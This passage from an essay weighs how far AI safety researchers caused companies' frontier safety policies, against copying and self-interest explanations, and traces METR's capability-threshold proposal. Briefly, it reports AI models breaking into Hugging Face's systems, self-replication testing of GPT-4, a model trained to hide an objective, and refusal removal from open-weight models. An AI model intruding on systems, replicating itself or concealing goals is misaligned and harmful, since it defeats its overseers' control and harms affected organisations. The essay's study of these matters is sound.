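Early adoptions can even help make others receptive to a policy. *Policy Diffusion*, a later paper on smoking rules, found that how common a policy was among the states connected to a given state predicted some of the ways people there framed the issue. If the same happens with AI, later companies needed less persuading because earlier ones had made a safety policy seem normal.

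### Copying a rival or hiring the same people

Companies differ from cities in one important way, which is that their staff move between them. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, wanted to know why organisations in the same field become so similar. They argue that competition no longer explains most of it, and that the state and the professions now drive the process. They describe three pressures:

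- **Coercive pressure** comes from political influence and the need to look legitimate. A company might publish a safety policy because a government expects one.
- **Mimetic pressure** comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what to do copy an organisation that seems to know.
- **Normative pressure** comes from a shared profession. People with similar training and contacts bring the same idea of good practice to whichever organisation employs them.

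Mimetic pressure fits the supply view well, because executives who are unsure what a responsible company does can copy Anthropic's policy without ever having met or believed a safety researcher.

Normative pressure looks almost identical to copying from outside, but it makes researchers a cause again. Suppose two companies each hire a head of safety, and both hires trained on the same fellowship. Each writes a policy with capability thresholds because that is how competent people in their field do it. Neither company has copied the other, and perhaps nobody has persuaded an executive of anything, but the policies take that form because a research community trained the people who wrote them.

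AI safety is a weak profession by the usual standards because it has no licence or common examination. But the shared forums and career advice that Ahmed and colleagues describe could instil common norms in the same way. If they do, companies that hired from the community should have more demanding policies than companies that only watched their rivals. The lack of thresholds at Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA might be a sign of this difference, though it might equally reflect what those companies build.

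Professionals also keep ideas out of the organizations they work in. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how World Bank economists resisted projects aimed at poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Engineers could similarly resist a safety proposal that depends on rough judgements about catastrophe, even if their chief executive likes it.

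### Before and after the tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink's main subject is how norms spread between states. A norm, in their sense, is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor, such as a state or a doctor. They divide a successful norm's life into three stages:

1. Committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some states to adopt it.
2. Once enough states have done so, others follow in a "cascade".
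3. People take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

A tipping point separates the first two stages. Before it, governments mostly need persuading, but after it they adopt because they want to look legitimate at home and abroad, to belong, or to think well of themselves.

Votes for women show the change clearly. Finnemore and Sikkink take their figures from a study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. It took from the Seneca Falls women's rights convention in 1848 until 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, even without such pressure. A historian's view of how much campaigners matter could therefore depend on whether they studied the early or the later adopters.

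The same could be true of AI safety commitments. Anthropic may plausibly have adopted its policy because researchers persuaded it, or at least worked closely with it. A company that signed the Seoul pledge beside fifteen others could have been conforming. If so, researchers caused the first commitment but only supplied the ideas for the second, although both companies promised much the same thing. An average across all adopters would describe neither company well. Conformity might also explain why eight of Seoul's twenty signatories never published a framework, since they only had to sign to fit in with the others.

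On the causal view, campaigners can still get some credit for the states that conformed. If campaigners persuaded the first twenty states, and the next forty-eight acted because the first twenty had, then the campaigners caused all sixty-eight adoptions, forty-eight of them indirectly. This holds only if nobody else was about to persuade the first twenty. The argument is also weaker for later adopters, because each had many predecessors to copy and would probably have conformed even if one of them had not adopted.

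Norm entrepreneurs also keep working after the tipping point. After European states signed the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped them teach the new rules to their soldiers, collected reports of violations and publicised them. METR does something similar when it publishes comparisons of company policies, since it is hard to pressure a company to conform unless somebody shows which companies have a policy.

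Finnemore and Sikkink say scholars have no theory of why a norm reaches its tipping point or how to predict it. They tentatively suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters. A ban on land mines needs the support of countries that make them, so French and British support in 1997 mattered more than support from a country that made none. The ban still spread without the United States. The one-third rule is hardly usable for AI because there is no agreed list of companies to count. The point about critical adopters applies better, since a safety commitment achieves little if the companies with the most capable systems stay out.

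### The whale scientists

The special issue in which Haas set out his theory of expert influence also includes a case where the experts mostly failed to get their way. Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, traced how whaling industry managers, environmentalists, and cetologists (scientists who study whales) competed to influence the International Whaling Commission.

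Peterson finds that cetologists shaped particular policies of the International Whaling Commission only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards. This was despite a treaty that required the commission to base its rules on scientific findings, and despite the American commissioners from 1949 to 1970 being trained cetologists. The commission adopted stricter procedures for managing whale stocks in 1974. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Pressure from the US government was central to making other countries comply.

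The cetologists had little influence at first, largely because they knew so little. Peterson quotes the fisheries expert John Gulland, who recalled that in 1955 there were virtually no quantitative studies of whale stocks. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) credits improved scientific advice with helping to turn the commission towards conservation, but argues that science later lost its influence once environmentalists had made whaling a battle over values. Estimates of how many whales a fleet could safely kill were of little use to people who thought it was wrong to kill any.

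This suggests that experts can hold the right jobs and still lose to a group with more money or more public support. In Peterson's account, though, the scientists had enough influence to rule out the most extreme options, blocking the heaviest exploitation in the 1940s and 1950s and the most complete protection later on. They helped determine which options were considered, much as Kingdon would expect, but they did this by removing options as well as supplying them.

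How strongly the whaling case counts against the influence of AI safety researchers depends on which group they resemble. Evaluators who measure what a model can do are rather like the cetologists who count whales. Researchers who campaign for a halt to AI development are closer to the environmentalists, who won a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982.

### Would somebody else have had a proposal ready?

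The supply view has a weakness, because a policy window is useless without a proposal and can close if no alternative emerges. If researchers had written nothing, the public alarm and political will might have faded without producing any commitment. If so, the proposal caused the adoption as much as the crisis did.

Defenders of the supply view can reply that several groups usually have a proposal ready. Brookings describes adoption as a choice among competing ideas, so removing one leaves the others. Suppose, for illustration, that four groups work independently and each has a 50% chance of having a usable proposal when there is an opportunity to adopt one. The chance that at least one is ready is about 94%. Without one of the groups it is still about 88%, so no single group makes much difference to whether anything gets adopted. If there is only one group to begin with, removing it cuts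 the chance from 50% to zero.

The argument that someone else would have supplied the ideas is a good reply to the claim that METR in particular caused companies to adopt safety policies. It is less convincing against the claim that the whole AI safety community did, because without the community several suppliers would be missing at once. AI ethics researchers, standards bodies and the companies' own lawyers could all have produced rules on testing or disclosure, but probably not capability thresholds. So it is plausible that some commitment would have appeared at about the same time without the community, but harder to show that its content would have been similar.

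The reply is also stronger for documents than for softening up. A competent official could have drafted a page like METR's in a few weeks, and some policy windows stay open that long. But softening up takes years of repetition. If executives and ministers accepted the idea in 2023 because they had been hearing for years that advanced AI might be dangerous, a substitute author could have succeeded only if someone else had spent those years saying so.

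## The case that companies adopt commitments to serve themselves

A company can benefit from a safety commitment even if its executives think the danger is exaggerated. A published policy can help persuade legislators that they don't need a strict law. It can also reassure customers and attract researchers who wouldn't want to work at a careless company. After a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, career advisers in the safety community encouraged engineers to join the new company. If a company's policy later becomes law, complying may cost its rivals more than it costs the company. A company that writes its own commitment can also choose which risks to cover.

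A company can save money by adopting a safety commitment that makes a strict law less likely. For example, it might expect such a law to cost it $50 million and put the chance of the law passing at 40%. If publishing a safety policy costs $2 million and lowers that chance to 20%, the company spends $2 million to save an expected $10 million, whatever its executives believe about AI risk. But if no legislature is considering a law, the policy saves nothing, and the company needs some other reason to publish it.

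Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, has pointed to the qualifiers in OpenAI's calls for regulation. OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, which would exclude everything it was already selling. On this account, companies expect some regulation and support mild rules to preempt stricter ones. West and her co-director, Amba Kak, also called the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a "stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for a law into closed meetings dominated by industry. But at one summit, according to the institute, Kak praised commitments to test systems before release, while warning against further entrenching a handful of private companies.

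The choice of risks can matter as much as the strictness of the rule. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination and bias, with a 2024 California bill that dealt mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet one standard and fail the other, and a company that makes promises only about catastrophes has promised nothing about biased hiring software. However, AI safety researchers also concentrate on catastrophes, and they put thresholds in their proposals because they think the worst dangers will come from future models. A sincere safety researcher would therefore have written roughly the same wording that West finds suspicious.

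### How officials come to depend on companies

What these critics fear is usually called regulatory capture, which can happen without anyone taking a bribe. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises it, a few firms with a lot at stake try harder to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have little at stake, so regulation often ends up protecting the firms.

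In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the main scholarly study of capture in AI, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term more carefully. They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so lobbying alone doesn't qualify. This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts interviewed for the study named fourteen different goals for AI regulation.

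Capture could happen in AI without anyone behaving badly. Take a government that wants to know whether a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon:

1. The company holds the information. It has the model and the test results, and officials see what it shows them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the people who know, and in AI those people often work for the dominant companies.
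2. The company has already written a policy on dangerous capabilities, so officials start from that. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the California and New York laws were built around companies' voluntary frameworks because legislators could not have passed anything otherwise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds that industry participation did much to shape the European code of practice. European legislators had added general-purpose AI to their act late and left that part vague.
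3. The company measures whether it has complied. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that under voluntary commitments the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results.

In a related problem that legal scholars call "legal endogeneity", a law takes its content from the organisations it governs. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that AI policy is prone to this problem, as privacy law was, and recommends that legislators write the standards into the statute after consulting academics and civil society as well as companies.

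Rost scored six ways of governing AI against six requirements from political theory. Companies' voluntary commitments failed four requirements, the worst result of any of the six ways. He was the only rater, and he concedes that the commitments may have failed because they are voluntary and not because the AI is so capable. He also says that the leading companies have invested more in safety than any law required, which is some evidence against the view that the commitments are only for show.

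The second step can also be read differently because METR helped to write the first of these policies. Someone at METR may think a law was copied from METR's document, even if a critic thinks it was copied from a company's.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) extend the suspicion to safety research itself. They argue that tests of AI models lead regulators towards voluntary "if-then" commitments (if a model can do X, the company will do Y) and make companies the technical authorities. Companies can also cite the immaturity of the tests as a reason to wait. In 2023, for example, OpenAI suggested that governments should help develop the "nascent" practice of evaluating risks. A good test can protect the public and still help a company avoid a law, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless.

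Proponents of this view see a precedent in 2018, when scandals led to talk of regulation and companies steered the discussion towards voluntary ethical principles. Google published its AI principles that year after its employees revolted over Project Maven, so it may have been responding to both its staff and the threat of regulation.

### Weak rules, or strict rules for rivals

In the popular version of the capture argument, established companies ask for strict rules to keep competitors out. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, made a moderate form of this argument in a November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the views about safety are "very genuinely held". But OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums, want to raise money from the public, and have little to stop customers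 from leaving. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Von Thun worries that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel".

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American companies' calls to slow AI development was "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models were undercutting those companies. She also believes that the companies have real safety concerns. Those concerns could explain the timing too, because in July OpenAI's own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

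The content of a rule may not show whether its supporters want to prevent harm or hurt rivals, either. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and people share the results online as "abliterated" models. A rule that safeguards must survive a model's release would therefore be easy for OpenAI to obey and might be impossible for an open-weight developer. An executive who wanted to hurt rivals would like that rule, but so might Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who thinks the harm from abliterated models outweighs their value to security researchers.

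Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that companies would obtain weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that developers weren't trying to use regulation to keep competitors out because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first argument is now out of date because the leading companies have large businesses to protect.

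A former congressional staffer suggested a more plausible motive to Wei and colleagues: large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they can then avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. That motive would fit laws that make developers publish a safety framework, since many of the largest developers already had one.

In 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence AI policy. One worried that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. But Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting isn't always harmful, and most of their interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

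Birhane, Angius and colleagues make a stronger accusation in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026). They list 27 mechanisms of capture, including "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. However, 25 of the articles came from a collection of reports about capture that the researchers had assembled. Two annotators read each article separately and, before discussing their answers, chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The researchers say they don't measure how much capture occurs. The excuse they found most often was that regulation stifles innovation, which a company can use to oppose rules openly without promising anything.

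People who want less regulation also use the regulatory capture argument. AI Now uses it to argue for enforceable law, while *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it to argue against a central government regulator. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, because companies make them when it suits their interests.

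People who hold the interest view need to choose between its two versions, or at least say when each applies. If support for a strict rule shows that a company wants to hurt its rivals, and opposition shows that it wants to avoid the rule, nothing the company does could count as evidence against the view. A fairer test is whether companies make promises that require them to give something up and don't burden anyone else.

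### Promises that cost something

Many commitments look as vague and undemanding as we would expect if companies adopted them to serve themselves. Some company policies have no capability thresholds, and some companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published a framework. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that the largest companies were weakening key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

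Anthropic's first policy is harder to explain as self-interest. No law required the policy's promise to pause, and the promise restricted only Anthropic, so it could have helped rivals. West, in remarks that the AI Now Institute reposted, described the policy as core to the company's safety effort.

Defenders of the interest view can point out that companies could already expect some law by then, since the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. They can also point out that a promise to pause later requires nothing of a company on the day it makes the promise, and that the company may be able to delete it, as Anthropic did in 2026. The testing and security work cost money immediately, but they also help to sell a product to cautious customers.

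It is less obvious why a company that wanted to prevent regulation would ask for it. In late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a gathering of AI safety experts that mandatory testing of powerful systems would soon be necessary, according to MLex. Saying so makes little sense as a way to avoid regulation altogether, but it makes more sense if he believed it or expected the required tests to resemble Anthropic's.

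### Would companies have done the research anyway?

The same argument applies to safety research, which companies were paying for before governments showed much interest in regulating advanced AI. If companies needed the research to sell their products, the AI safety community may have made little difference to it.

In 2026, people in and around the effective altruism movement argued online about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A sceptic said that companies would have done this research anyway, because customers don't want a black box. One defender replied that the tools work, citing an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. The sceptic thought the set-up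 was artificial. But another participant pointed out that a successful experiment couldn't settle the sceptic's main question, which was whether the community had made the research start earlier or grow faster.

Comparing companies is a better test of whether customers drive interpretability research. If they do, companies with similar customers should do similar amounts of it. The same defender roughly counted citations to recent papers and expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank ahead of OpenAI under almost any definition of the field, with other companies far behind. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, so demand alone doesn't explain the difference between them. This evidence is only suggestive, because citation counts are a crude measure and a company known for safety may profit more from such research than its rivals would.

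Market demand also explains the later work better than the early work. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and later co-founded Anthropic, attended an effective altruism conference dominated by AI risk in 2015, long before companies had many chatbot customers to reassure. Companies might have started the research themselves once they had products to debug, but probably later than researchers did.

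Training AI systems from human feedback is another example of safety work that quickly became commercial. Paul Christiano and other researchers, several of them concerned about safety, published a method for doing this in 2017. People compare two things a system has done, and training makes it behave more like the one they prefer. The method later helped make chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and some critics think this accelerated the race that safety researchers feared. Any company with a rude or erratic chatbot would have wanted something similar, so in this case the researchers probably affected the timing more than the eventual result.

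### When the founders already believe it

Ideas about safety shaped Anthropic's interests from the start, which complicates the view that companies adopt commitments to serve themselves. Its founders left OpenAI after a dispute with the executives and said that they wanted to put safety first. Most of them, and many of their early employees, had been deeply involved in effective altruism and related circles. They attracted staff and investors who shared their concerns. By 2023, a safety policy was in Anthropic's interest partly because of the people who had founded, staffed and funded it.

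This argument resembles Haas's point that experts can help determine what a state thinks its interests are. If it is right, the research community was a cause of Anthropic's policy even if the company adopted it entirely out of self-interest, because without the community Anthropic would have wanted something else or would not have existed. The argument doesn't extend to every adopter. NVIDIA, for example, was not founded to make AI safe, and reputation or imitation better explains its policy.

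Sincere beliefs don't always lead to caution either. While still at OpenAI, Amodei argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful competitors caught up. Anyone who reasons this way has a safety motive for raising more money and building stronger models, and perhaps for relaxing a promise that would let a rival overtake. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes personal greed a less convincing explanation of what they do. But they can give away more if the company is worth more, so they also have a charitable reason to want it to grow.

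## What evidence could tell these views apart

Anthropic's 2023 policy fits all three views. METR helped develop it, it appeared six weeks before the Bletchley summit, and Anthropic had something to gain from looking careful. To choose between the views, we need evidence we would expect under one view but not another.

| Question | Causal view | Supply view | Interest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they adopt at all? | Mostly where researchers have close contact with the people who decide | After a crisis, a summit or other adoptions, with or without such contact | Where a promise pays, for example by heading off a law |
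| When? | Soon after researchers gain access or make a new argument, even in a quiet year | Soon after a shock or a deadline, perhaps years after the proposal | When a strict law looks likely, or customers start to ask |
| With what content? | Close to the researchers' proposals, including the expensive parts | Close to the researchers' proposals, or to whichever earlier policy was handy | Close to the proposals where they are cheap or burden rivals, and vague elsewhere |
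| Do they keep it? | Yes, at some cost, while researchers hold posts or bargaining power | Until attention moves on | Until keeping it costs more than breaking it |

We would expect policies to have nearly the same content under the causal and supply views, so finding METR's ideas in a company's policy does not help us choose between them. Timing is more useful, because a policy adopted when no law is pending and no summit is coming is hard to explain under the supply view. The last row is the best test of the interest view, but only once a commitment becomes expensive to keep. Even then, a broken promise doesn't show that researchers had no part in getting the company to make it.

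### Comparing places with and without advocates

The obvious test is to compare places where advocates were active with similar places where they weren't. The political scientist Michael Mintrom did this in *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997) to find out whether advocates made US state legislatures more likely to take up school choice, the idea that parents should be able to choose among schools. He sent a postal survey to members of the education policy elite in each of the 48 contiguous states and combined their answers with published statistics for 1987 to 1992. He identified advocates in 26 states.

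Mintrom used event history analysis, a method that Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, had applied to state lotteries. Each row of data describes one state in one year and, as in Shipan and Volden's study of smoking rules, a state stays in the data only until it adopts the policy. Mintrom therefore had at most 288 rows for each outcome, and the question for each row is whether the event happened that year. In simplified form, the model is:

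logit(p) = a + b·advocates + c·peers + d·other factors

Here p is the chance that a state that has not yet adopted does so this year, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The number b measures how much the presence of advocates changes those log odds when peers and other factors stay the same. If b were 0.7, advocates would roughly double the odds, raising a 4% chance to nearly 8%. The number c measures the effect of adoptions by peers, such as neighbouring states. A large b would favour the causal view, whereas a large c with b near zero would favour the supply view.

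Berry and Berry point out that in a model that includes only peers, similarity would look like copying. Two poor farming states, for example, might both start a lottery because both need the money. Once the model also includes the states' finances, c should shrink towards zero.

Mintrom found that the presence and actions of advocates significantly raised the chance that a legislature would consider school choice, and that it would approve it. The finding about approval matters more here, because the supply view is consistent with advocates getting ideas onto the agenda. Mintrom and Vergari (1998), in *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion*, added that advocates who were more involved in policy networks were more likely to achieve their legislative goals.

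This is some of the best statistical evidence that advocates affect adoption, but b may overestimate their effect. Wikisum's *Mintrom*, a set of anonymous student notes, mentions two reasons for caution. Advocates tend to appear where the government already seems receptive, so some of those states might have adopted school choice without them. People also remember winners better than losers, so survey respondents are more likely to name an advocate whose bill passed.

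The same model wouldn't work well on AI companies. METR lists only twelve companies with frontier safety policies, all adopted between September 2023 and December 2025. Twelve adoptions are too few to estimate the effects of advocates, peers and several other factors at once. We also can't use the order of signing to look for copying among companies that signed the Seoul pledge on the same day.

Even with more companies, a study would probably have too few without advocates to make a useful comparison. Mintrom could compare 26 states that had advocates with 22 in which he identified none. But one research community was probably in touch with nearly every leading AI company, so "advocates" would equal 1 in almost every row. The model could then estimate a + b, the log odds for a company with advocates, but not how much of that sum is b. A researcher could try to measure how close the contact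 was instead, but companies that already care about safety probably invite closer contact.

American states might be a better subject. Only three have frontier AI laws, which is too few to study what leads states to pass them, but a researcher could follow Mintrom and study which legislatures considered such laws.

### Looking for traces in a single case

When there are too few cases to compare, we can use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence we would expect if each rival explanation were true. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, which build on categories that Stephen Van Evera formulated in 1997. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it.

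Suppose the claim is that researchers persuaded a certain company to adopt a safety policy. All four examples are invented.

- **Straw in the wind:** passing makes the claim a little more likely, and failing makes it a little less likely. The company hired two people from a safety fellowship the year before it published its policy. This is mildly encouraging, but it may have hired them to do something else.
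- **Hoop:** failing eliminates the claim, but passing only keeps it alive. The executives must have met the researchers' arguments before they decided. If emails show that they decided in March and first heard the arguments in May, the arguments didn't persuade them.
- **Smoking gun:** passing confirms the claim, but failing hardly damages it. Board minutes show that the directors rejected a policy, listened to a researcher, and then reversed their decision because of what she said. Few companies would release such minutes, so we shouldn't conclude much from not having them.
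- **Doubly decisive:** passing confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals, while failing eliminates the claim. The company has two divisions with the same customers, competitors and legal worries, and each decides for itself. Researchers brief one of them, chosen by lot. If only that division adopts a policy, the briefing is the obvious explanation. If neither does, the briefing failed.

Testing whether researchers' influence came before a company's commitment requires choosing a date for when that influence began. METR and Anthropic worked on Anthropic's policy together, so the relevant date is when they began talking, not when METR published its proposal.

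Collier notes that doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, but that several weaker tests together can sometimes be as conclusive. He illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer appears to have been murdered. Holmes works out that the horse kicked the man, mostly by ruling out the two other suspects, since the other clues against the horse are fairly weak.

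For an AI company, the equivalent would be to show that no legislature was considering a strict law, no rival had a policy to copy and no customer had asked for one. This works only if the list of other possible causes is complete. If nobody checked whether the company's insurer had demanded the commitment, the researchers might get credit for the insurer's influence.

The same clue can also count as a different test depending on what we already know. The trainer had a surgical knife with him when he died. If such a knife is extraordinary, it proves that he meant to harm the horse, but if it is a bit odd, it only suggests this. Similarly, wording that appears in both a researcher's draft and a company's policy is strong evidence of borrowing if nobody else writes that way, but weak evidence if everyone in the field does.

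Events that played no part in an outcome can still be evidence of what led to it. In the story, the trainer lamed several sheep for practice. The sheep had nothing to do with his death, but they support Holmes's account of what he was planning. If researchers persuaded a company's executives, we might expect side effects too, such as careful testing of models that the company uses only internally and never advertises. A company that wanted a policy only for show would have little reason to pay for such testing.

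### How far a clue should move us

The four tests sort evidence into types, but they don't say how much to change our minds. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think the types are unnecessary, since evidence always supports a claim to some degree. They would rather ask how likely the evidence is if each rival claim is true, and then apply Bayes' rule:

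posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | view A) / P(evidence | view B)

The prior odds are how likely we think view A is, relative to view B, before seeing the evidence. P(evidence | view A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if view A is true. Evidence that is equally likely under both views does not change the odds, even if it looks impressive.

In an invented example, view A is that researchers changed the content of a company's safety policy, and view B is that the company would have written the same policy without them. We start by giving each view a 50% probability.

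The company then thanks METR in its announcement. Suppose the chance of this is 80% if researchers changed the policy. It might still be 60% if they didn't, because thanking a respected evaluator is polite and makes the policy look better. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so our belief in A rises only from 50% to 57%.

Now suppose we see two drafts instead, and the company changed one specific threshold just after a researcher proposed that change. We might give this a 50% chance if researchers influenced the content and a 5% chance if they didn't. The ratio is 10, which would raise belief in A from 50% to 91%, or from 20% to 71% for someone more doubtful at the start.

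Even so, the drafts are not decisive by the standard of Fairfield and Charman, who measure evidence in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels. They suggest calling evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. The company's thanks amount to about 1 decibel.

The 91% also measures only content. A company editing its second draft has probably already decided to publish something, so the drafts are almost no evidence of whether it would have adopted a policy without the researchers. We would need evidence from before the first draft to determine that.

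The lack of a public trace is weak evidence against the causal view when companies keep their drafts private. If we could read every draft and found no such change, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5/0.95, and belief in A would fall from 50% to 34%. If companies let outsiders see only one set of drafts in ten, the chance of finding the change would be 5% under A and 0.5% under the other view, and finding nothing would lower belief in A only to about 49%.

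Fairfield and Charman also warn against counting related evidence as independent. Three independent clues, each as strong as the company's thanks, would raise our confidence from 50% to 70%. But if METR's website repeats the company's announcement and a newspaper repeats the website, the two repetitions add little evidence.

The rule applies only to views that can't both be true, but the interest view is compatible with the other two. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations sometimes coexist. Comparing narrower claims solves this problem. For example, "the company would have adopted no policy that year without the researchers" and "it would have adopted one anyway" can't both be true, whatever the company's motives were.

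None of these probabilities comes from data, and Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary. But writing them down can show where people disagree. A critic might say that company lawyers often change thresholds for their own reasons, so the 5% should be 30%. Belief in A would then rise to only about 63%. The two sides could then check how often lawyers do this.

### Who claims the credit, and who denies it

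Much of the evidence about influence is people's statements about who had it. Fairfield and Charman advise treating such evidence as "this person said X", not as X. In one of their examples, a president's close adviser tells them that Congress agreed to negotiate over a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. The adviser might well say this if it were true, but would also have an excellent reason to say it if the president's chief of staff had actually bribed members of Congress.

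Funders, advocates and critics of the AI safety research community all have reasons to exaggerate its influence on policy. Officials often gain by denying that influence, because admitting that a privately funded group changed their minds makes them look weak, or worse. They may all be sincere, since most people find it easy to believe a flattering account of what they did.

An official's denial is therefore weak evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of officials influenced by researchers would deny it, and 90% of those not influenced would too. A denial then lowers the probability that researchers influenced the official from 50% to 44%. But if all the other officials say that researchers changed their minds, one such statement raises the probability from 50% to 75%. The same reasoning applies to a funder who says that an expensive grant achieved nothing, or a critic who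 concedes that a law would have passed anyway.

Berry and Berry observe that when adoptions stretch over many years, the officials responsible for the early ones have probably left by the time anyone asks, or have "untrustworthy memories". Emails and drafts from the time are usually better evidence, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know that anyone would dispute who deserved credit. However, the company or ministry that owns them decides which ones to release.

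## Where capability-threshold policies came from, 2023–2024

AI companies tested their models for dangerous abilities before any of them had a frontier safety policy. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside experts to test whether the model could help people make weapons or break into computers. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. ARC found early versions ineffective at this, according to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023). Anthropic worked with ARC on a similar test of a model resembling Claude 2. ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023.

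By the summer of 2023, several companies had promised the White House that they would test for self-replication. A company could have kept that promise and still continued training a model that it found could replicate itself. METR wanted companies to announce beforehand what they would do if a test went badly.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says that he and METR set out in 2023 to "develop and pitch the basic idea" of capability-threshold policies. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. It also says it had been consulting "several parties" before it published, and a note there cites remarks about responsible scaling by a California state senator, British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic. So the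 idea had reached a company and some politicians before METR's post appeared.

### How one threshold works

METR's proposal has five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR's example of a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon shows how the first four work together.

1. The company names the ability that worries it. Here, the model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work in detail.
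2. It names the safeguards that would make such a model safe to have. METR suggests two. Users must be unable to get this help from the model, and thieves must be unable to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since they could then get round the restrictions.
3. It tests for early signs of the ability.
4. It acts on the result. If it can't prevent misuse, it doesn't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no more models with this ability until its security improves.

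A company with both safeguards can keep selling the model, which may also be very useful for medical research. The fifth part, accountability, means that outsiders can check whether the company is doing all this and that the company can't quietly change the rules.

The tests have to be frequent enough to give a warning before a model gains the dangerous ability. Anthropic's first policy required a test whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, a measure that treats better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic also designed the tests to give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so that the warning comes at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test, at 396 units, gives the warning before the model reaches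 600. If Anthropic tested only after every tenfold increase, the next test would come at 990 units, which is too late.

A capability-threshold policy works only if its tests measure the right thing. METR warned that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably gave early warnings without constant false alarms.

### What the policies were for

Karnofsky gives three goals for the original project. The first was to pressure companies to build safeguards. A company that has publicly said a model is unsafe without a certain safeguard will work hard to build it in time, to avoid embarrassment. The second was to get companies to try out practices that regulators could later require. The third was for the policies to spread knowledge of the risks, by linking test results to specific ways a model might cause harm.

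He says that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal, although many critics at the time assumed it was. He had reasons to remember it this way, since he was judging his own project and defending a later decision. After joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025, he led the work on the 2026 revision that dropped the company's promise to pause.

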